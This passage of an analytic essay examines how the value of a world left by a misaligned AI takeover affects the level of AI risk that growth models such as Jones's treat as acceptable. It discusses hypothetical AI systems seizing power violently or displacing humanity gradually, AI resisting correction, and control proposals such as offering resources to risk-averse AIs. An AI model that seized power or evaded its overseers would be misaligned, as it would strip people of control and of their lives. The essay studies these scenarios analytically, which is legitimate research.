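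For a pessimist, the effect has the opposite sign. Tomasik gives an example in which a human civilization in space would cause half a unit of suffering and an alien one would cause a full unit. Human expansion then reduces expected suffering if the probability that aliens would otherwise colonize the same space is above 50%. If there is also a 50% chance that humans lose control to something as bad as the aliens, that probability has to be above 75%.

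### How much suffering is likely, and how much it counts

A claim that s is negative combines a prediction about how much suffering a successor world will contain with a moral judgment about how much happiness it takes to make up for that suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the second a "normative exchange rate".

The people most worried about suffering predict a less gloomy future than one might expect. The center thinks the future will probably contain more happiness than suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that go extremely well, so a typical future may be much less good than the average. Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that human expansion into space will cause more suffering than it prevents. His estimate explicitly leaves out happiness, so it doesn't mean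 that the future has a 70% chance of being bad. A galaxy with a trillion happy people and a thousand miserable ones would contain more suffering than an empty galaxy.

A suffering risk therefore need not make s negative. The center gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. That would be an immense disaster, but the future would still have ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one.

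*Suffering-focused* views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The mildest versions weight suffering more heavily than happiness. On the strictest, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Some defenders of person-affecting views accept an intermediate position, the asymmetry, on which adding miserable lives makes a future worse but adding happy lives does not make it better.

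The usual reply is that people often accept pain for the sake of something good, as when they train for a marathon. But the runner who suffers also enjoys the finish, while a simulated animal eaten alive in a successor world gets nothing from the bliss of a mind on another planet. This difference is a good reason to weight suffering more heavily, but it doesn't show that the weight should be unlimited. If it were, one person's agony would make any future worse than nothing, however wonderful it was for everyone else.

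The exchange rate between happiness and suffering can change the sign of s even when people agree on the facts. Suppose a successor world contains 200 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. Suppose also that Jones's human future, worth 325 units when γ = 2, contains 345 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. A successful AI adds 16.7 units of happiness to the human future, as in Jones's model.

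| Weight on suffering | Successor world | Human future without AI | Risk cutoff if catastrophe leaves the successor | Risk cutoff if catastrophe leaves an empty world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (symmetrical) | +150 | +325 | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0 | +265 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | −300 | +145 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 20 | −800 | −55 | 2.2% | none |

A planner who weighs suffering and happiness equally thinks the successor world is better than an empty one, while a planner who gives suffering ten times the weight thinks it is much worse. The second planner is more cautious than the first about a catastrophe that leaves a successor, but less cautious about one that leaves an empty world, because the human future also contains suffering and the second planner therefore values it less.

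### Whether human survival improves the future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine the same question for humanity in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up the welfare of all sentient beings and assume most of it will come from a civilization that spreads through space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that today's world grows but otherwise stays the same. Most humans seem content with their lives, but most farmed animals live on factory farms in conditions that probably make their lives worse than nothing. Wild animals outnumber both, and many die painful deaths soon after birth. In the article's model, total welfare is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They conclude that extrapolating from today's world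 can't settle whether the total would be positive.

Their more persuasive argument is about what future agents will want. Those agents might value what we would value after careful thought, things we are neutral about, or exactly what we think is bad. The last seems very unlikely, because few goals are precise opposites of ours. If some agents deliberately create happy minds and hardly any deliberately create miserable ones, the deliberate effects will be good on balance. They could outweigh the side effects, since a mind designed to be happy would produce far more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed to do a job.

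This argument supports human survival better than it supports a misaligned successor. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with welfare would create few happy or miserable minds on purpose. The sign of s would then depend on how its workers and simulations happened to feel, which nobody knows yet.

Some people argue that humanity should survive whatever the future looks like, because wiser descendants could decide not to expand if expansion would do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds little value, because people wise enough to hold back would probably have expanded fairly humanely anyway, and the cruel or indifferent agents who cause the worst futures would not hold back. When they gave the value of the future a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 in their units, the option to hold back was worth about 0.07.

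They find that preventing extinction is good on most views that judge actions by their effects on welfare. On the most skeptical view they can construct, which focuses strongly on suffering, preventing extinction from causes other than AI is roughly neutral. Preventing extinction by misaligned AI still looks good on that view, because such an AI would also spread through space and would probably care less about suffering than humans do.

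Critics think this is too optimistic. In a reply, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argue that some kinds of suffering may be too bad for any number of happy minds to outweigh. An essay from the Sentience Institute proposes "cautious longtermism", which means making sure a future in space would be worth living in before humanity goes there.

### Replacement by force as a wrong

Some people think it would be wrong for an AI civilization to take the world from humanity by force, even if nobody died early and the successors were happy. On this view, the takeover is a wrong in addition to any deaths it causes. Similarly, a squatter who throws a family out of their house wrongs them, even if he finds them another that is just as good and takes better care of the first.

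Jones's social welfare function does not count such a wrong. It depends on how many people there are, how much they consume and when, so a theft and a gift with the same results get the same score. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise assume that actions should be judged by the state of the world they bring about, not by whether they follow a rule.

A modeler could represent the wrong of forced replacement as a penalty. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a successor with s = 1 removes the risk cutoff. If a forced replacement also carried a penalty of 100 units, a little under a third of the value of the human future, the cutoff would return at 14%. But a fixed penalty can be outweighed. A successor with 100 contented minds per human would be worth about 30,000 units, so a 100-unit penalty would barely affect the planner's decision. Many people who believe in rights would object that a theft does not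 become acceptable when the thief has a large enough family. An infinite penalty would avoid that problem, but the planner would then have to refuse any action with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a forced replacement.

It is also unclear who would commit the wrong. A misaligned AI might be no more responsible for its actions than an earthquake, which wrongs nobody when it destroys a city. Its builders would be responsible, though, and they might act wrongly even if all went well. Bradley and Saad note that someone can wrong others without harming them, by taking undue risks that happen to turn out fine.

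A penalty for imposing the risk would apply as soon as society adopted the AI, whether or not a catastrophe followed. In the same model, with a catastrophe valued at zero, a penalty of 10 units would lower the cutoff for acceptable risk from 4.9% to 2.0%. A penalty above 16.7 units, about 5% of the value of the human future, would cancel the AI's entire benefit, and no risk would be acceptable. A welfare function can include a number for the wrong of imposing the risk, but that number has to come from a moral theory, and according to many theories of rights, no such number exists.

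### Would an indifferent AI cause much suffering?

An AI running a galaxy would have reason to use efficient workers, and workers that feel no pain might take fewer resources to build and be less likely to rebel. DiGiovanni thinks much depends on how hard it is to design useful minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is easy, suffering on a vast scale is unlikely to arise this way, but if it takes even a modest effort, an AI indifferent to suffering may not make that effort.

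The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that there are many possible routes to disaster, and only one of them has to happen. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one disaster. That is correct, but one could list just as many ways for an indifferent AI to create happiness by accident. The center's better argument is that people more readily judge an outcome bad than good. Many would see little value in a few seconds of bliss in a mind with no past or future, but would still think a few seconds of agony in the same mind were bad. Anyone who shares that reaction has a reason to expect s to be only somewhat below zero for an indifferent AI.

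### Similar risks under human control

Humans could cause many of the same disasters. Some people want to seed other planets with life, which would spread the suffering of wild animals. An AI that saw no beauty in nature would have no reason to do this. Humans also tend to believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and a dictator with advanced technology could act on that belief for a very long time. Tomasik thinks some paperclip maximizers would cause more suffering than an AI with human values, and others would cause less.

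DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces suffering risks. Such work makes an indifferent AI less likely, but it could also help a cruel ruler control a powerful system, or produce an AI with almost the right goals instead of one with entirely wrong goals. DiGiovanni has more confidence in research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflicts with one another.

This makes a human future worse, particularly one with advanced AI, but it doesn't make a successor world any better than an empty one. Jones's comparison is with a future without advanced AI, where people couldn't create trillions of digital minds.

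### When an empty world looks attractive

If outcomes can have negative value, extinction may seem better than survival. In the last row of the table above, even the ordinary human future is worse than nothing, so the planner would welcome any AI that killed everyone and then shut down. Most people would take this as proof that the planner's values are wrong.

A negative s alone does not establish the conclusion, however. Someone who thinks the human future would be good already wants to prevent the catastrophe, and thinking the successor would be terrible gives them another reason to do so. They might also want developers to design AI systems that would stop working, rather than build a civilization, if they escaped control.

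Tomasik thinks human expansion would probably increase suffering, but he argues against trying to stop it because an attempt would almost certainly fail and would turn other people against anyone concerned about suffering. He would rather make a deal in which humanity spreads through space but takes strong precautions against cruelty. He also allows a 30% chance that he is wrong about the effect of expansion. These practical reasons are sensible, but they would lose their force if somebody could end the world in secret. A firmer objection is that killing people is wrong even when it would increase total welfare, which is another moral claim that a welfare function can't easily represent.

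### Outcomes the models cannot express

Growiec and Prettner leave lives worse than death out of their model. They call this restriction essential because they set utility at death to zero. Anyone whose consumption falls below the subsistence minimum dies. Possible human suffering under AI rule appears only as one of several pressures that raise the risk of extinction. Only the AI might face a future worse than nothing, in a scenario where it expects negative utility and switches itself off.

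Jones's formula allows negative flow utility, but only when people are poor. With γ = 2, a year of life is worse than death if consumption is less than a seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living, so economists have a good reason to avoid negative utilities in their models. But consumption is the only thing that makes a year of life better or worse in either model, so a prisoner under torture would have the same utility as a free person with the same consumption.

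A planner in these models would therefore pay nothing to turn a takeover that kept people alive in misery into one that killed them quickly, or to make a successor's workers less miserable. To include such outcomes, a modeler has to directly assign a negative value to the world after the catastrophe, since no level of consumption could produce one.

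## Choosing a level of risk when the successor's value is uncertain

Few people claim to know what a successor world would be worth. A planner who still has to decide can assign a probability to each possible value of s, then choose the option with the higher expected value.

### Using the average

In the one-time gamble, using the AI has an expected value of (1 − δ)U₁ + δsU₀. The uncertain number s appears only once, multiplied by quantities that don't depend on it. The planner can therefore replace s with its mean, s̄, and get the same answer as by working through every possibility. The cutoff becomes

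δ* = δ₀/(1 − s̄(1 − δ₀)).

This shortcut works only if s is independent of everything else in the formula, including how likely a catastrophe is and how good the human future would be.

Suppose a planner with Jones's γ = 2 and a published cutoff of 4.9% sees a 40% chance that the successor world is worth nothing, a 40% chance that it is worth half as much as the human future, a 15% chance that it is worth just as much, and a 5% chance that it is ten times as bad as the human future is good. The mean is

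0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = −0.15,

which gives a cutoff of 4.3%. This planner thinks a successor world would probably have positive value, yet accepts slightly less risk than Jones's planner. If the worst case is −2 instead of −10, the mean rises to 0.25 and the cutoff to 6.4%. If it is −7, the mean is exactly zero and Jones's 4.9% is correct.

A planner who gives even odds to s = 0.5 and s = −0.5 is sure that a successor world would not be worth zero, but should still use the published cutoff because the average is zero. Economists can't assume that the possibilities will balance like this, though, since in the first example the 5% tail outweighs everything else.

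A small chance of a very good successor can raise the cutoff much more than a small chance of a very bad one can lower it. With a 5% chance of s = 10 in place of −10, the mean is 0.85 and the cutoff is 25%. If that 5% chance is of s = 13 instead, the mean reaches 1 and the cutoff disappears.

The planner has to average the values of s, not the corresponding cutoffs. Averaging the cutoffs in the first example would give 21% instead of 4.3%, mostly because the 15% chance of s = 1 brings in a cutoff of 100%. A majority vote has a similar problem. If 100 people held these four opinions in the same proportions, 55 of them would accept a 9% risk, but averaging their values of s would still give a cutoff of 4.3%. The vote ignores how bad an outcome the five most pessimistic people expect.

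The same reasoning applies to the choice that Catalini and colleagues describe between treating AI agents as parasites (λ = 0) and as descendants (λ = 1). Their formula multiplies the agents' welfare by λ, so a planner who thinks both views equally likely can use λ = 0.5.

### When s depends on other things

A successor's value may depend on how it came to power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a set of possible endpoints, with a separate probability for gradual, permanent disempowerment. According to the paper, its descriptions of these endpoints need not share a scale. A planner who gives each endpoint its own s puts them on one scale, and must supply the value judgments needed to compare them.

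Suppose the successor has an s of 0.6 if AI systems displace humanity gradually and −0.5 if they seize power violently. A successful AI is worth 1.05 times the human future when γ = 2, so gradual displacement loses 0.45 times the value of the human future and a violent seizure loses 1.55 times that value. Removing a percentage point of violent risk is therefore worth more than three times as much as removing a point of gradual risk, a difference that a single average s would hide.

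Some AI systems are also more likely than others to take over, so the average successor can differ in value from the average system that people might build. Suppose developers are equally likely to build a system with s = 0.5, which has a 2% chance of replacing humanity, and a system with s = −0.5, which has an 18% chance. The average system has an s of zero, but nine out of ten replacements would come from the system with s = −0.5. The average successor therefore has an s of −0.4, and the cutoff is 3.5% instead of 4.9%.

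Averaging s causes a different error when the value of the human future is uncertain. Suppose that future is equally likely to be worth 100 units or 500, while a successor would be worth 100 in either case. The ratio s is then either 1 or 0.2, and its mean of 0.6 gives too much weight to the case where humanity has little to lose. The planner should instead divide the successor's 100 units by the human average of 300, which makes s about 0.33. If AI would improve either human future by 5%, the right cutoff is 7.1%, but using the mean ratio would give 11%.

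### Waiting to learn more

Jones notes that his model leaves out delay and says it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for pauses in which people work on safety. During a pause, people could also learn more about s, for example by studying machine consciousness or the goals that AI systems acquire in training.

Learning s first can be valuable even to a planner who would go ahead today. If the planner faces the mixture whose worst case is −2 and a 5% risk of catastrophe, the risk is below the 6.4% cutoff, so the planner uses the AI and gains 3.6 of Jones's units on average. A planner who learned s first would go ahead only if it were 0.5 or 1, and the expected gain would rise to 5.5 units. Waiting postpones the benefits, and people who have grown richer in the meantime gain less from the AI. With Jones's growth and discount rates,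 it would still be worth waiting up to about seven years to learn s for certain, provided the risk stayed the same and the successor's value kept pace with the human future's.

At a 1% risk, by contrast, the planner would go ahead whichever of the four values of s was correct, so learning s would be worth nothing. Research on s matters most when the risk lies between the cutoffs for the values people take seriously.

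A definite answer may never come, since part of the disagreement is moral and scientists have no accepted test for machine consciousness. Seven years is therefore the upper limit on the wait in this example. Partial evidence would justify a shorter wait, unless the AI also became safer during those years.

### Whether extreme values should dominate

In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* on LessWrong, the reader who asked whether digital humans count also asked whether wealth would have diminishing returns for digital people who could rapidly copy themselves. If extra resources make more minds instead of richer ones, s has no obvious ceiling.

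Suppose there is a 1% chance that s is 1,000 and otherwise it is zero. The mean is 10, so the planner accepts any risk. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that s is −10 million returns the mean to about zero and the cutoff to 4.9%. The planner's choice therefore depends on guesses about unlikely values of s that nobody can check.

There are serious reasons to count such possibilities. Society already acts on risks of about one in a million in aviation safety and asteroid defense. A rule that ignored every possibility below some probability would also depend on how people described the future, because anyone could get a 1% possibility ignored by splitting it into a hundred versions of 0.01% each. Large values of s also have a basis, because copying could give an AI civilization far more minds than a human one.

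Engineers can estimate tiny risks in aviation because they have records of millions of flights, but nobody has records of AI civilizations. If one outcome accounts for nearly all of the mean, guessing its probability as one in a million when it should be one in ten million makes the mean almost ten times too high. Some beliefs about the successor's value, s, give no finite mean. If s has a one-in-two chance of being 2, a one-in-four chance of being 4, a one-in-eight chance of being 8, and so on forever, each possibility adds 1 to the mean, so the total grows without limit.

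Jones faced a similar problem with wealth and preferred a utility function with a ceiling, because without a ceiling, the prospect of infinite consumption would justify almost any gamble. An economist who accepts a ceiling on each person's welfare for that reason has some grounds to accept one on the value of whole worlds too.

However, such a ceiling needs its own defense, because the cutoff depends on it almost as much as on s. If no world can count for more than ten times the human future, the 1% chance of s = 1,000 adds only 0.1 to the mean, and the cutoff is 5.4%. If the limit is a hundred times, the mean is 1 and the cutoff disappears.

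MacAskill takes a more moderate position on suffering. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, he estimates that bads such as suffering should count for roughly four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. In the last section's example, both the successor world and the human future contained some suffering, and the cutoff was 8.7% when happiness and suffering counted equally. Counting suffering in both worlds four times as much lowers the cutoff to 5.9%, and counting it ten times as much lowers it to 3.6%. The strictest views about suffering therefore affect the decision but don't determine it.

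Whatever makes a successor extremely valuable may also make a future in which humans keep control of advanced AI extremely valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a successful AI would be worth 1,000 ordinary human futures and a misaligned one would be worth 500. Averaged with Jones's usual values, success is worth about 11 human futures and catastrophe about 5. Because even catastrophe is worth more than an ordinary human future, the planner would take any risk rather than never build the AI. But removing one percentage point of risk is now worth 6% of an ordinary human future, about six times as much as under Jones's usual values alone. So extreme values may favor building AI eventually while making it more important to build it safely.

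On balance, an extreme value deserves some weight if there is a known way for it to come about, such as the mass copying of workers with bad lives, and very little otherwise. The two cases are not sharply distinct, so economists should publish their results both with and without the extreme values.

### Lowering the risk or improving the successor

Governments and developers can use s for more than a yes-or-no decision. They can also try to make a catastrophe less likely, or to make the world after a catastrophe better. If they fix the value of that world at zero, only making a catastrophe less likely can look worthwhile.

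At a 10% risk with s = 0 and γ = 2, raising s by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 325 = 3.25 units. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% is worth 0.01 × 341.7 = 3.42 units, which is almost the same. In general, one percentage point of risk is worth as much as an increase in s of

0.01 × (U₁/U₀ − s)/δ.

| Risk of catastrophe | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
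| 10% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

At a 1% risk with s = 0, the successor would have to become slightly better than the ordinary human future to match the value of removing the risk. At a 50% risk, raising s by 0.02 is worth as much as cutting the risk by one percentage point. Improving the successor therefore makes the most sense to people who think a catastrophe is likely and hard to prevent.

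MacAskill compares preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, eliminating the risk would add 2% of the best future's value, while perfecting the surviving future would add 72%. He gives extinction and misaligned takeover a value of roughly zero, so his comparison does not include improving the world after a takeover. But if takeovers made up the whole 20% risk, raising their value from zero to 10% of the best future would add the same 2% as eliminating the risk.

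Work on AI values could do some of this. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. He proposes this to improve futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe, but the same values might also make AI a better successor if people lost control.

Catalini and colleagues similarly distinguish between supervising AI agents and designing agents that stay close to human intent when nobody can supervise them. In their model, alignment without supervision decays over t years as

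τ(t) = τ(0)e^(−ηΔm·t),

where τ is the degree of alignment, Δm the gap between what agents can do and what people can check, and η (eta) the speed at which agents drift. Halving η doubles the time it takes for alignment to fall by half. Design that slows the drift could make a catastrophe less likely and also leave a better successor if one happened. Catalini and colleagues do not calculate the second effect.

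Other proposals work almost entirely by reducing the risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests giving AI systems diminishing returns to resources, like the humans in Jones's model, as an extra defense in case they turn out misaligned. Suppose an AI that tries to seize everything has a 50% chance of succeeding and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people must offer it half of everything to make cooperation equally attractive. If its utility is the square root of its share of resources, a quarter is enough, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which is also the expected utility of trying to seize everything.

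Humans would lose little by making such an offer if Jones is right about diminishing returns. With γ = 2, giving up a quarter of all consumption forever after a successful launch lowers the value of success by 2.8 units, or less than 1%. The offer would be worth making if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It would do little to raise s, however, because an AI that is cautious about resources can still have worthless or terrible goals.

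Attempts to raise s can lower it instead if they end in a near miss. A project with a 90% chance of raising s from 0 to 0.3 and a 10% chance of lowering it to −3 would change s by −0.03 on average, so it would do slightly more harm than good.

Success in developing better successors could also encourage recklessness. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 lifts the γ = 2 cutoff from 4.9% to 9.3%. A society that then accepted a 9.3% risk would gain nothing overall, because at the cutoff the gamble is worth the same as never using the AI. People alive today would be worse off than under the old limit, since their chance of dying would nearly double. Developers who work on better successors therefore have reason to keep the limit on risk where it was.

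### Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war

A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no AI civilization behind, at least if it happened before AI systems could maintain themselves. If economists assign every kind of extinction a value of zero, a percentage point of AI risk is as bad as a percentage point of pandemic risk. If AI catastrophes leave successors with value s, the point of AI risk is 1 − s times as bad as the point of pandemic risk, with both losses measured against the ordinary human future. It is twice as bad at s = −1, half as bad at s = 0.5, and no loss at s = 1.

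The uncertain planner's two mixtures therefore lead to opposite priorities. Extinction by AI is 15% worse than extinction by a pandemic if the mean of s is −0.15, and 25% less bad if the mean is 0.25. If the two risks are the same size and cost the same to reduce, the planner should work on AI under the first mixture and on pandemics under the second.

Three considerations narrow the gap. Someone who counts only people now alive ranks the two outcomes equally at any s, since everyone dies in both. A virus that a terrorist designs with an AI's help should be grouped with pandemics, because it leaves no successor. An empty world may also have some value to a planner who barely discounts the future, if another intelligent species could evolve there.

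The value of the future that people save may also depend on the threat. MacAskill credits Philip Trammell with the point that a world which needs saving from catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future is probably worth less than average. We may be able to infer a good deal about how well a society runs itself from a narrow escape from its own AI, but little from a natural pandemic or an asteroid. Suppose the world saved from AI would be worth 0.8 of an average human future. If s = 0.5, saving it gains only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 1 for a world saved from an asteroid.

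The comparison also affects how long to delay AI, if a well-behaved AI could protect humanity from other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk. A planner who cares only about the very long run should wait until AI risk has fallen to about 1%. At that point, another year of delay would remove 0.1 percentage points of AI risk and add 0.1 points of risk from the other dangers. These changes balance only if both kinds of extinction are equally bad. With s = 0.5, the planner should launch when AI risk has fallen to about 2%, and with s = −1, to about 0.5%.

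### Reporting the results

An economist can start by stating whose welfare counts, separately from the formula for how well off each individual is. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) does this with a "welfare-status assignment", a rule that specifies which entities have a welfare function. An entity that is only a tool has none. Changing the assignment changes whose welfare is counted but not how each individual's welfare is calculated, so readers who disagree about whether AI systems' welfare counts can still use the same model.

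Economists can also show how the conclusion changes with the moral view. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* examines what three moral perspectives each imply about unaligned AI, so readers can weight the answers themselves. Economists using a growth model can do the same by reporting δ* over a range of s that includes negative values and values of 1 or more. If they also publish a single best estimate of s, they should give the probabilities behind it, because a mean of zero can reflect either indifference or hopes and fears that cancel out. They should also separate the risk of catastrophes that leave a successor from the risk of those that don't.

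Readers who have no idea what s is may find it most useful to know how high s must be for a given risk to be worth taking. With γ = 2, a 10% risk is worth taking only if s is above 0.54, or above −2.7 if the AI would also halve mortality. At a 25% risk, the two thresholds are 0.85 and −0.23.

These thresholds show when a better estimate of s would help. Someone confident that s lies between −2.7 and 0.54 does not need a more precise estimate to decide whether to accept a 10% risk, because the advice in that range depends on whether AI would halve mortality.
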